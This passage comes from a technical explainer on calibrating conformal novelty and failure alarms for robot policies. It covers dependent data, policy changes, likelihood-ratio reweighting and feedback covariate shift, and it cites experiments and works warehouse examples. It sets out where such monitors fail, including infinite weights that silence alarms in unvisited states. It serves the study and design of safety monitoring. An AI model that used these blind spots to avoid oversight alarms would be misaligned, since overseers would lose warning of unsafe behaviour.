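| STAC, real chair pushing | 10 | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| Surgical robot, wrist camera, constant | 19 | 5% | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| Surgical robot, wrist camera, band | 19 | 5% | 0% | 87.5% |
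| FIPER, constant | 50 simulated, 10 real | 1–10% | 13% | 59% |
| FIPER, band | 50 simulated, 10 real | 1–10% | 16% | 72% |
| FIPER, separate quantile at each step | 50 simulated, 10 real | 1–10% | 35% | 91% |

FIPER's per-step rule had by far the most false alarms, as expected from repeated checks. The rate was still well below 99%, because neighbouring steps depend on one another and both scores had to be high to raise an alarm. The rule also gave the earliest warnings, and Römer and colleagues preferred it for their main results. That choice is reasonable if a late alarm is much worse than an unnecessary stop, but it gives up the guarantee.

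The two rules with a guarantee also exceeded their targets, which averaged 5.5%. One likely reason is that the test episodes included changed objects and starting positions, so some successes were not exchangeable with the calibration episodes. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the image score on the same episodes, and they acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate sets.

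Ten real episodes are too few for a 5% target, because the lowest false alarm rate they can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia's chair-pushing robot had one false alarm in ten successful episodes, which is consistent with 9%, although ten test episodes can hardly distinguish 9% from 5%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) also calibrated on ten successful episodes for each real task, and on 20 for each simulated one. Its score is the disagreement between two copies of a policy about what to do next. Overall, this score raised no alarm in 81% of successful episodes, compared with 58% and 54% for two scores that look only for unfamiliar observations and often reacted to changes the policy could handle.

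STAC missed most of the failures on the object-covering task because its score detects erratic plans, and the policy tended to drop the cloth too early in a smooth, consistent way. Agia adds a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about video, to judge whether the robot is making progress. Together the two monitors caught 88% of these failures, with false alarms in 11% of successes. The proof covers only STAC, and when either monitor can raise the alarm, their false-alarm rates can add up.

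Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, take a different approach to reducing misses. They train the score on both failed and successful episodes, using only the final outcome as a label. They then calibrate a band on held-out successes alone, so the false-alarm guarantee does not require future failures to resemble those used in training.

### Why stopping at the first alarm is harmless

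The calibration episodes ran to the end with no alarm to interrupt them. In use, an alarm may end an episode, which seems to make new episodes different from the calibration episodes.

With a threshold calibrated on whole episodes, the false alarm guarantee holds even if the agent behaves differently after an alarm. Suppose the same episode runs twice with the same chance events, once with a working monitor and once with a muted one. The two runs are identical until the first alarm, so the working monitor raises an alarm in exactly those episodes where the muted run's score crosses the threshold at some point. For a familiar episode, the muted run is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, so the chance of this is at most α. The guarantee does not extend to the states after an alarm if the agent then behaves differently, because those states come from a process that the calibration episodes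 never sampled.

The argument holds only if the monitor has no effect before it fires. STAC took Xu and colleagues 1.45 seconds per step to compute because it samples 256 possible action sequences each time, so they left it out of their real-robot tests. If a robot has to pause for its monitor, its episodes already differ from those in the calibration set. They also differ if an operator sees the score climbing and intervenes early.

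Stopping an episode at an alarm also means that nobody can observe whether the robot would have succeeded, so the operator cannot measure the false-alarm rate from the stopped episodes. To measure it, the designer has to let some episodes continue after an alarm, where that is safe.

### Calibrating on one long run

Some agents have no natural episodes. A warehouse robot may work for months without a reset, so the designer has one long record of n dependent states.

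The standard model for such a record is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A fixed policy in a fixed environment produces a Markov chain if the state description is complete. The mixing time, t_mix, measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. It is the number of steps after which the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. After k mixing times, the difference is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

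If the designer calibrates on all n states as though they were exchangeable, the false-alarm rate per state can miss its target by an amount of order

√(t_mix · ln n / n).

Roughly speaking, n dependent states carry as much information as n/t_mix independent ones. Suppose the robot records one state per second and has a mixing time of one minute. An eight-hour shift gives 28,800 states, so the formula gives an error of √(60 × 10.3 / 28,800), or about 15 percentage points, which is three times a 5% target. With 30 shifts, the error falls to about 3 points. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the formula leaves out a constant.

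Thinning reduces the dependence by keeping only widely spaced states. If the designer keeps one state every 20 minutes, the gap is 20 mixing times, and each kept state is within about one part in a million of being independent of the one before. One shift supplies 24 such states, enough for a 5% alarm level. For a familiar state at least 20 minutes after the last of them, the false-alarm rate is at most 4%, plus an error of less than 0.01 percentage points.

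Thinning throws away most of the data. By the rough count above, the shift's data were equivalent to about 480 independent states, and a threshold based on 24 varies much more from one shift to another than one based on 480 would. Closer spacing gives a steadier threshold but a looser guarantee.

Thinning still controls the false-alarm rate per state. To limit interruptions, the designer can cut the record into one-hour blocks with 20-minute gaps between them and treat the highest score in each block like an episode maximum. Nineteen blocks take 25 hours of recording, and setting the threshold at the largest of their maxima limits false alarms to about 5% of hours.

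All of this depends on knowing the mixing time, and a short record can make it look much shorter than it is. If the warehouse robot does only aisle work on Mondays, that day's scores appear to settle within minutes. A 5% threshold calibrated on that day alone would be 0.95, and when the robot returned to the dock, 55% of its moments there would raise an alarm.

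## Why does the guarantee fail when the agent's policy changes?

The ranking proof holds only if a new familiar situation is exchangeable with the calibration data. The situations the robot meets depend on its policy, so changing the policy can break this condition. Calibrating only on aisle work fails once the robot returns to the loading dock, and a new policy can make that kind of mismatch permanent.

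### How the policy enters the data

Let p(s₀) be the probability that an episode starts in state s₀. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. The probability of a whole episode is the product

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

with one policy term and one environment term for each step. A new policy changes every π and leaves p and P alone. That is enough to change the visitation distribution, which is how often the agent reaches each state.

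Suppose the warehouse robot heads for the dock with probability 1/90 at each step in the aisles, and heads back with probability 1/10 at each step at the dock. In the long run it spends 10% of its time at the dock. If a new policy raises the first probability to 1/10, the robot spends half its time there, even though the floor, the shelves and the effect of each action are the same as before.

Small differences also accumulate over an episode. If the new policy differs from the old one in 1% of its choices, up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of 100-step episodes contain at least one different action, and everything after that action may differ too.

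### The same threshold under a new policy

Half the dock scores and none of the aisle scores exceed the warehouse threshold of 1.0, so under the old policy the false-alarm rate is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

Under the later policy, which splits its time equally, the rate is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

At one check a second, there are 7,200 false alarms in an eight-hour shift instead of 1,440. The false alarm rate within each zone is the same as before, so the increase comes entirely from the change in the mix of zones.

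A policy change can also leave the threshold too high. If the new policy keeps the robot in the aisles, the alarm never sounds on a familiar state. The lack of alarms doesn't show that the threshold still fits, because a threshold of 0.95 would now be enough for a 5% false alarm rate. With the higher threshold, the robot misses a hazard that scores 0.97.

Recalibrating under the half-and-half policy would raise the threshold to 1.4 and bring the rate back to 5%, but it would also cause more misses. Separate thresholds of 0.95 in the aisles and 1.45 at the dock would hold the rate at 5% however the robot split its time between the two zones, as long as the policy didn't change the mix of situations within each zone. If the robot started to favour the busiest corner of the dock, the rate would rise above 5% again, though by less.

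Calibrating on whole episodes doesn't help either. Suppose each episode takes place entirely in one zone, and one in ten is a dock episode. Half of the dock episodes then exceed the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate per episode. If the policy changes so that half of all episodes are dock episodes, 25% of episodes contain a false alarm. The guarantees for robot monitors reflect this limit. Römer and colleagues state theirs for new successful episodes of the same policy, and Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, state theirs for episodes from the same distribution as the calibration set. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) covers safety controllers that change from one round of episodes to the next. It states that a threshold is valid only for the policy that produced its data, and adds a margin for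 the next policy.

### Four causes, and a change that is different

The simplest cause is a replacement policy that does not depend on the calibration data, such as an update that the manufacturer trained at another site. The calibration points are still independent draws from one distribution, but new situations come from another. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, describe the new distribution in this case as fixed in advance. In principle, the designer can correct for the change by giving more weight to the calibration points that the new policy makes more likely.

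The problem is harder when the robot learns its new policy from the calibration data, which statisticians call feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) classes policy optimisation as this kind of shift because the new data depend on the old. Suppose, for example, that the warehouse has 20 identical aisles, with five calibration scores from each, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After training on these records, the robot works only in the aisle with the lowest maximum score. The designer then sets the threshold at the highest of that aisle's five scores. The false-alarm rate would average 1 in 6, or 17%, for an aisle picked in advance, but it averages about 50% for this one. The robot chose the aisle because its calibration scores happened to be low, and new scores there follow the same distribution as in every other aisle.

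The threshold can also change the agent's behaviour directly. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured this in simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. Their score measures how much the robot's planned movements vary when the instruction is reworded. They set a conformal threshold for a 10% alarm rate, using episodes in which the robot always carried out a fixed number of actions before looking again. A robot that kept to this schedule exceeded the threshold on 15.6% of its steps. A robot that looked again sooner whenever the score was high exceeded it on 33.3%, because it took more of its readings in high-scoring states. The 15.6% is already above the 10% target, possibly because the calibration and test tasks differed, so the effect of the feedback should be measured from 15.6%, not from 10%.

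The last cause is that other agents react. Lorry drivers might begin to wait outside when the robot is at the dock, which changes what the robot sees there. If they have always waited for robots, that habit was already part of P, and the new policy only makes it appear more often. If they adopt the habit because of the new policy, P itself changes from the robot's point of view. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) lists the behaviour of other actors, along with mechanical wear and weather, among the things that can change an environment after training.

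A real change in dynamics is a change in P with the policy held fixed. For example, a robot travels further after the same braking command when the floor is wet. The designer may want an alarm in this case, since nobody checked the reward on a wet floor. When only π changes, each action still has the same effects, and the extra alarms come from places the designer has already approved.

A score built on transitions can respond to a change in policy even when P stays the same. Mittag and colleagues score each step by how poorly a learned model predicts the next state from the present state and action. They assume a fixed policy and compare each score with the normal value for that moment in the episode. A robot that visits the dock at a different time would look abnormal by that standard even if the model predicted every step equally well. Prediction errors also vary from one kind of situation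 to another, so a new policy can raise them by leading the agent into situations that are harder to predict.

### How large the error can get

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on the loss of coverage that holds for any data. The limit uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

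Let Z be the sequence of n calibration points followed by the new point, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new point and the i-th calibration point swapped. Give each calibration point a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Then

false-alarm rate ≤ α + [w₁ d(Z, Z¹) + … + wₙ d(Z, Zⁿ)] / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where d is the total variation distance. Ordinary conformal calibration sets every weight to 1. If the data are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, every distance is 0, and the usual guarantee returns.

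In the warehouse, a swap matters only if one point comes from the aisles and the other from the dock. Before the swap, the probability that the calibration point is in the aisles and the new point is at the dock is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. After the swap, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. The distance is therefore 0.4, and the bound on the false-alarm rate is 45%, while the true rate is 25%.

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible score. Barber and colleagues also prove a version that compares only the scores and is never looser. With it, the distance falls to 0.3 and the limit to 35%. When the calibration data and the new situation are independent, a more direct argument gives an even lower limit. The probability that a score falls in any given range, including the range above the threshold, differs between the old and new policies by at most the distance between their score distributions.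 That distance is 0.2, so the limit is 5% + 20% = 25%, which equals the true rate.

The bound is less useful in practice than this example suggests, because a designer seldom knows the distances. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether the error rate will go up or down. The extra term is added to α and doesn't shrink with it, so the bound becomes very loose when alarms are meant to be rare. If α is 1 in 28,800, or one false alarm per shift, a distance of only 0.01 would allow nearly 290 per shift.

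### What fixed weights can and cannot do

The threshold is a quantile of the weighted scores. The designer gives high weights to points that resemble the present situation and low weights to doubtful ones. They must choose these weights without looking at the data. The natural choice is to make the weights shrink with age, so that each point counts for 99% as much as the next newer one.

Suppose the robot switched policy k checks ago, its checks are independent, and the designer has added every familiar situation since then to the calibration set. With this fading rule, the excess over α is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% after 100 checks and 5% after 300. Under slow drift, where the distance between a calibration point and the present grows by 0.0001 with each check, the excess never passes 2%.

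Barber and colleagues tested the weighted rule on prediction intervals with a 10% target error rate. In simulated data with two abrupt changes, ordinary conformal prediction had an error rate of 16.5% and the weighted version 11.6%. On Australian electricity records, the rates were 14.8% and 11.0%. Where nothing changed, the weights did not weaken the guarantee.

But fading reduces the amount of usable data. With the 99% rule, the weights of all past points add up to about 100, so the method cannot achieve an alarm level below 1 in 101, no matter how long the record is.

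Fixed weights don't help right after a policy change, because every calibration point then comes from the old policy. In the warehouse, every distance is 0.4, so any weighted average of them is also 0.4. The designer can shrink the excess only by shrinking all the weights towards zero, and then the alarm never sounds. The designer also can't give more weight to dock points, because those weights would depend on the data, and this form of the bound doesn't cover data-dependent weights. Even later, someone still has to confirm that the situations the method adds are familiar.

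### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by calibrating a conformal novelty alarm on one learned policy and then reporting its false-alarm rate under another in the same environment, though several come close.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used 192 short recorded movements of a real robot arm folding, picking and pushing objects. A learned model predicted what the camera would show after each action, and the score was its prediction error. Larger movements tended to give larger errors. To imitate a policy change, they drew calibration data mostly from small movements and test data mostly from large ones, keeping the robot and the model the same. They report how often prediction sets contain the true outcome. A set misses the outcome exactly when the score exceeds the threshold, so each miss corresponds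 to a false alarm.

| Distance between calibration and test data | False alarms, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Most the distance allows, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 10.5% | 18.4% | 35% |
| 0.46 | 18.7% | 31.0% | 56% |
| 0.64 | 29.1% | 45.0% | 74% |

The last column gives the direct limit for independent data, which is α plus the distance. The experiment isolates the effect of the mix of situations but did not include a second policy, and a real one might change the mix by more or less than this. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports the same pattern for one-step decisions, where ordinary prediction intervals fail more often as the new policy moves further from the old one.

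Li and colleagues set a threshold on one set of tasks and applied it to another, using a different trained version of the robot's policy for each set. The threshold was meant to be exceeded on 10% of steps but was exceeded on 39%. Because the tasks and the policy both changed, the increase can't be attributed to the policy alone.

Other studies moved monitors between policies without reporting false-alarm rates. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, trained a failure detector on one robot policy's episodes and tested it on another's. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector trained on the policy π0.5 scored 0.82 on the policy ACT, but one trained on ACT scored 0.52 on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a missed grasp by moving on to the next object and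 coming back, which a detector trained on ACT may classify as failure. If so, the detector is raising false alarms on behaviour that ACT never showed.

*OGAM* (2026) applied the same 5% rule to four robot policies and got thresholds of 1.99, 1.79, 2.83 and 2.04, but did not test one policy's threshold on another. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) call their monitor policy-agnostic because it needs only camera images, but they warn that the thresholds can become out of date if the operator drives the robot differently.

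A person steering a robot is also following a policy, so the policy changes when a detector is calibrated on human demonstrations and then used on a learned policy. Agia and colleagues found that detectors calibrated this way flagged the learned policy's successes as failures, the opposite of the error that Huang and colleagues' surgical robot would have made.

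## Can old calibration data be reweighted to fit a new policy?

A designer who knows how a policy change will alter the mix of situations can choose better weights than ones fixed in advance, which can't repair a threshold right after the change. If the warehouse robot is about to spend half its time at the dock instead of a tenth, the designer can give old dock scores more weight and old aisle scores less to match the new proportions. If the designer knows the right weights, this restores the guarantee exactly. But reweighting also reduces the amount of usable data, and for long episodes it can leave almost none.

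The method is simplest when the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration data.

### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

The right weight for a data point z is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the point is under the new policy than under the old one:

w(z) = probability of z under the new policy / probability of z under the old policy.

In the warehouse, an aisle state has weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and a dock state has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced conformal prediction with these weights in 2019, and Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès later extended it to many tests at once. For a new situation with score S, the weighted p-value is

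p = (w_new + total weight of the calibration points that score at least S) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration points),

where w_new is the weight of the new situation itself. The alarm sounds if p ≤ α, as before. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

To see why it works, suppose someone shuffles the n calibration points and the new point into one pile, so that nobody can tell which is new. If zᵢ is the new point, the probability of the data is the new-policy probability of zᵢ times the old-policy probabilities of all the others. That equals w(zᵢ) times the old-policy probabilities of every point in the pile, and this last product is the same whichever point is new. Therefore

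P(zᵢ is the new point, given the pile) = w(zᵢ) / (sum of all n + 1 weights).

If the pile holds nine aisle states and one dock state, the probability that the dock state is the new one is 5/(9 × 5/9 + 5) = 50%, compared with 10% without a policy change. The rest of the proof is the earlier counting argument with unequal weights. The alarm sounds only when the new point belongs to a group of top-scoring points whose combined probability is at most α, so the false-alarm rate is at most α.

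With a large calibration set, the weighted threshold t for a 5% alarm level solves 0.5 × (1.5 − t) = 0.05, because only dock scores exceed 1.0 and they now carry half the total weight. This gives t = 1.4, the same threshold as fresh calibration under the new policy.

### What the guarantee requires

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) point out in *KMM-CP* that the guarantee is exact only when the designer knows the ratios. If the ratios are estimated, the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. The extra error is at most half the absolute difference between the estimated and true weights, averaged over the old data. Suppose the designer expects the robot to spend 40% of its time at the dock and it actually spends 50%. The estimated weights are 2/3 and 4, and the bound allows up to 10 percentage points of extra false alarms. The actual increase is much smaller, with a threshold of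 1.375 instead of 1.4 and a false-alarm rate of 6.25%.

Reweighting also requires the old policy to have had some chance of reaching every situation the new one reaches. If the new policy takes the robot into a cold store that the old one never entered, the ratio there is infinite. As w_new grows, the weighted p-value approaches 1, so the alarm cannot sound in the cold store, however strange the scene. A novelty alarm should do the opposite, and a designer would do better to treat the lack of calibration data as a reason to sound the alarm.

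Finally, the response to each input must stay the same. A policy change may alter how often the robot brakes on a smooth floor, but not the effect of braking there. This setting is called covariate shift. Whether the assumption makes sense for an alarm depends on the kind of score.

### What weighting costs in data

When some points count for more than others, the data carry less information than their number suggests. The standard formula for the effective sample size is

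(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Of 1,000 calibration points in the warehouse, about 900 have weight 5/9 and 100 have weight 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360.

No cleverer way of choosing the threshold avoids this loss in general. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that for any threshold rule there is some distribution of scores on which the real false-alarm rate strays from its target by an amount of order

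√(average squared weight × α(1 − α)/n).

The average squared weight here is 2.78, and 1,000/2.78 is again 360.

For the warehouse alarm, even 360 is too high. All the false alarms come from dock scores above 1.4, and only about ten of the 1,000 calibration points score that high, each with weight 5. Pournaderi's variance formula gives a typical deviation of 1.5 percentage points from the 5% target, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 unweighted calibration points. About 200 unweighted calibration points would give the same deviation as the weighted set. In general, the relevant quantity is the average weight among the fraction α of new situations with the largest weights, which is 5 in the warehouse.

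The same formula can also show that the loss is smaller than the worst case. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new, so its weight is about 21. A worst-case calculation would treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller. But the subgroup accounts for only a fifth of the 5% that matters, so the average weight there is 5.2 and the loss is about four times smaller.

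Weighting also changes the smallest possible p-value, to w_new/(w_new + total calibration weight). With 1,000 calibration points, this is about 0.06% in the aisles and 0.5% at the dock, compared with 0.1% everywhere without weights. If the designer allows one false alarm per shift, or 1 in 28,800 checks, the alarm cannot sound at the dock without about 144,000 calibration points.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, measured this effect on nine standard anomaly-detection data sets. They estimated the weights from the data and set a 10% target for the false discovery rate. On WDBC, a set of breast-tumour measurements with 178 reference points, the ordinary method found 28% of the anomalies and the weighted one found none. Because they split the data at random, the true weights should have been close to 1, so the loss came mostly from estimating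 weights that weren't needed. On a satellite data set with about 2,200 reference points, detection fell only from 25.9% to 24.9%.

Multiplying w_new by a random number between 0 and 1 again removes the floor under the p-value. With this random draw, the weighted method found 9% of the WDBC anomalies and the unweighted one found 44%. The draw helps little when the new situation has a large weight, because even the most extreme score can get a p-value anywhere between 0 and a high floor. Hennhöfer and Preisach recommend fitting a smooth curve to the weighted scores, which found 35% of the anomalies in the same data. This loses the finite-sample guarantee, although false discoveries stayed near the target in their tests, with one mild violation.

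### Tasks that arrive independently

How a designer obtains the ratio depends on what counts as one data point. The easiest case is a series of separate tasks in which one choice does not affect the next task. Suppose a sorting robot receives parcels at random and sends each to a left or right conveyor belt, and the novelty score measures how far the delivery time differs from a prediction for that parcel and belt. The old policy chose left 80% of the time and the new one chooses left half the time. The probabilities of the parcel and of the delivery time given the belt cancel, so the ratio is just

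π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s),

which is 0.625 for the left belt and 2.5 for the right. If the robot logged its action probabilities, the designer has nothing to estimate.

The ratio is harder to find when the score does not use the action, for example when it compares the delivery time with a prediction made from the parcel alone. The designer then needs the ratio of delivery-time probabilities under the two policies, which *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* estimates with a model of the outcomes. In simulations with 500 calibration points, Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, found that such a method missed its target when the outcome model was wrong.

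As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues select a subset of the old data that looks as if the new policy had produced it. For each parcel, the designer draws an imaginary action with probability proportional to π_new/π_old and keeps the record if that action matches the real one. In the robot example, the imaginary action is left with probability 20% and right with probability 80%. The designer keeps 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of records as left choices and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% as right choices, so the mix is even. Drawing the imaginary action from the new policy itself would keep 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of records as left choices and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% as right choices, which leaves the mix at 80 to 20.

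The designer may keep a larger share of some kinds of parcel than others, and ordinary weights correct for that. These weights depend only on the two policies, so an inaccurate outcome model cannot invalidate the guarantee.

Four versions of the method were tested on records from an experiment in which a short-video company with two million daily users randomly chose who saw a pop-up. They covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of outcomes against a target of 90%, which is equivalent to a false-alarm rate of 9.0% to 10.4%.

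### Whole episodes

When a threshold limits the share of episodes with any alarm, each episode is one data point. A new policy changes only the policy terms in its probability, so the environment terms cancel, leaving

w(episode) = [π_new(a₀ | s₀)/π_old(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × …

The designer therefore needs no model of the building. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same cancellation applies to other agents. If one car in a race changes its policy and its rivals keep theirs, the rivals' choices drop out of the ratio even though the rivals react to the car's new behaviour. The old policy must have given some probability to every action the new policy might take, which rules out most robots that always take their single best action.

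Reweighting is difficult for long episodes because an episode's weight is a product with one factor per step. If every action in a 50-step episode is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the episode's weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. One such episode would outweigh 1,000 ordinary ones.

Some episodes are less extreme, and the effective sample size measures the average effect of reweighting. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at every step, and the old policy gave each a probability of 50%. The table gives the effective number of episodes left from 1,000, which is 1,000 divided by the average squared weight.

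| New action probabilities | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 905 | 608 | 370 |
| 60% and 40% | 676 | 141 | 20 |
| 70% and 30% | 227 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

A 5% alarm level needs at least 19 equally weighted episodes, so 1,000 episodes of 100 steps are barely enough after a modest change to 60% and 40%. The selection method of Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. If each step keeps 32% of the records, as in the parcel example, five steps keep about 0.3%, or about seven of 2,000 records.

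Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, applied whole-episode ratios to a simulated shop that decides each day how much stock to order. To predict an episode's total profit, they averaged these ratios over past episodes with the same starting stock and profit, which smooths out some of the extremes. The old policy made a random order 40% of the time. For a new policy that does so 50% of the time, their formula gives a largest possible weight of 1.25⁴⁰, or about 7,500, after 40 steps.

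They also tried training a neural network to predict the weights. When the policies differed a lot, most weights were close to 0 and a few were enormous, so the network had difficulty learning anything except to output 0. With the averaged weights, the conformal methods stayed closer to their 90% target than a method that reweighted the profits directly. At 40 steps, the direct method met the target only when the two policies were almost the same.

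Any alarm on a running episode has a further problem, because the threshold formula includes the new episode's weight, which is unknown until the episode ends. Kuipers and colleagues use the largest weight that any plausible continuation could have, which they find by simulating continuations with a learned model. This choice can only raise the threshold. Pournaderi leaves the new point's weight out of the formula, so one fixed threshold applies to every new situation, and compensates by aiming for a slightly lower false-alarm rate.

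In their racing simulation, Kuipers and colleagues predicted the positions of three cars four steps ahead. The old policy replaced its planned action with a random one 20% of the time, and the new policies did so more often. They aimed for 5% of outcomes to fall outside the predicted region.

| Random actions under the new policy | Outside, unweighted | Outside, weighted | Weighted threshold | Threshold from the new policy's own data |
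|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 1.742 | 1.689 |
| 50% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.754 | 1.714 |
| 70% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 1.867 | 1.766 |

The unweighted threshold was 1.692 throughout. Weighting brought the error back to about 5%, but its threshold was somewhat higher than the new policy's own data would have given, so an alarm using it would miss more. In a second simulation, with three agents moving around landmarks, coverage without weights fell by up to 20 percentage points. The weighted method met its 95% target for small policy changes but fell below it for larger ones because the simulated continuations underestimated the largest weight. Over 12 steps, the predicted region was infinite, meaning an alarm could never sound, in 1% of cases under the smallest policy change and 5% to 7% under the others.

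### Single states

An alarm that checks every state needs a ratio of visitation distributions, which is how often the new policy brings the robot to a state divided by how often the old one did. This ratio does not grow with the length of the episode, so it is 5 at the dock whether the robot runs for an hour or a month. But it depends on both the building and the policies, so logged action probabilities are not enough to calculate it. The warehouse designer could calculate it from the robot's chances of moving between zones because the example has only two. Foffano and colleagues mention long-run visitation as a possible way around the growing product but leave it for future work.

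In a real building, the designer would have to estimate the ratio from states visited under both policies. A common method trains a classifier to tell old states from new ones. If the classifier thinks that a state is new with probability c, the estimated weight is

(c/(1 − c)) × (number of old states/number of new states).

If the warehouse data had 1,000 old states and 200 new ones, 100 of each would be dock states, so c would be 0.5 at the dock and the weight would be 1 × 5 = 5. The aisles would have 900 old states and 100 new ones, so c would be 0.1 and the weight would be 1/9 × 5 = 5/9. As with calibration data, the states should be widely spaced or come from separate episodes.

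This method requires data from the new policy, which the robot has to collect before it has a reliable threshold. The estimate can also be poor when the two policies rarely visit the same places. Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested several estimators on predictions about drug molecules, using the 15% of molecules least like the rest as the new data. The table shows the gap between target and actual coverage in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%.

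| Property predicted | No weights | Classifier | Kernel mean matching | Kernel mean matching, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| General toxicity | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Harms the heart | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Acts against HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Classifier weights nearly solved the problem for general toxicity but made it worse for HIV. Kernel mean matching looks for weights, none larger than 30, that make the weighted old data resemble the new data across many features at once, without estimating a ratio. It did better than the classifier on four of the five tasks, though weighting still produced errors of 32 points on one task. The last column excludes the half of the new molecules that the old data represent worst, so its guarantee doesn't apply to them. A robot would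 still encounter the excluded situations, so a designer who copied this approach would have to refer them to a person.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues also bound the coverage error by the sum of two terms, one for the remaining mismatch and one that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. At an effective sample size of 360, the second term alone is more than 26 percentage points. The bound therefore explains why concentrated weights are harmful, but it is too loose to certify an alarm.

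### What an alarm means after reweighting

When scores are based on prediction error, the input is the present state and action, and the response is the next state. Reweighting corrects for the change in which inputs occur under a new policy, but it assumes that the response to each input stays the same. If the floor, the motors and the surroundings still behave as they did, the alarm sounds on at most a fraction α of steps. If braking has a different effect because the floor is wet, the response has changed and extra alarms are correct. The alarm therefore tests the same assumption that the weights rely on.

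A score that depends only on the state, such as the state's distance from the average familiar state, has no response to hold constant. Reweighting such scores changes the definition of familiar from "like the states in the old data" to "like the states that the new policy normally visits". Hennhöfer and Preisach likewise define their false-alarm guarantee relative to the normal data at the time of use.

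In the warehouse, this does no harm, because the designer tested the reward in both zones and only their proportions changed. But suppose the new policy also takes the robot down a ramp where nobody has checked the reward. A classifier trained to tell old states from new ones would give large weights to the old states that most resemble the ramp. If those are cluttered dock scenes with high scores, the threshold rises and the ramp may not be flagged as novel. To keep the original meaning of a false alarm, the designer has to estimate the ratio from new states that somebody has confirmed as familiar. That takes a person's time and can't happen until the robot has visited those states.

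### When the agent learned from the calibration data

The simple weights are wrong when the agent used the calibration data to choose the new policy, a situation called feedback covariate shift. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 in work on protein design. A laboratory measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses the model to choose a promising new protein. The choice depends on the measurements, so the new protein is not an independent draw from any fixed distribution.

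The shuffled pile still gives the right weights, but the calculation is longer. If zᵢ was the new point, the agent must have learned its policy from the other n points, so the weight of zᵢ is

w(zᵢ) = probability of choosing zᵢ under the policy learned from all the other points / probability of zᵢ under the old policy.

The agent would have learned a slightly different policy for each choice of i, so the designer has to repeat the training n + 1 times.

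In the earlier example of 20 identical aisles, the robot chose the aisle whose five calibration scores had the lowest maximum, which raised the false-alarm rate from 1 in 6 to about 50%. To apply the correct weights, the designer checks, for each of the aisle's six scores, including the new one, whether the robot would still have chosen this aisle if that score had been the new one and the other five had been the calibration scores.

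Suppose the new score is the highest of the six. If it is lower than the maximum in every other aisle, the robot would have chosen this aisle whichever of the six scores was the new one. The weights are then equal, the p-value is 1/6 and the alarm sounds. If it is higher than the maximum in some other aisle, the robot would have gone elsewhere had this score been in the calibration data. The highest score can then only be the new one, so its p-value is 1 and the alarm stays silent.

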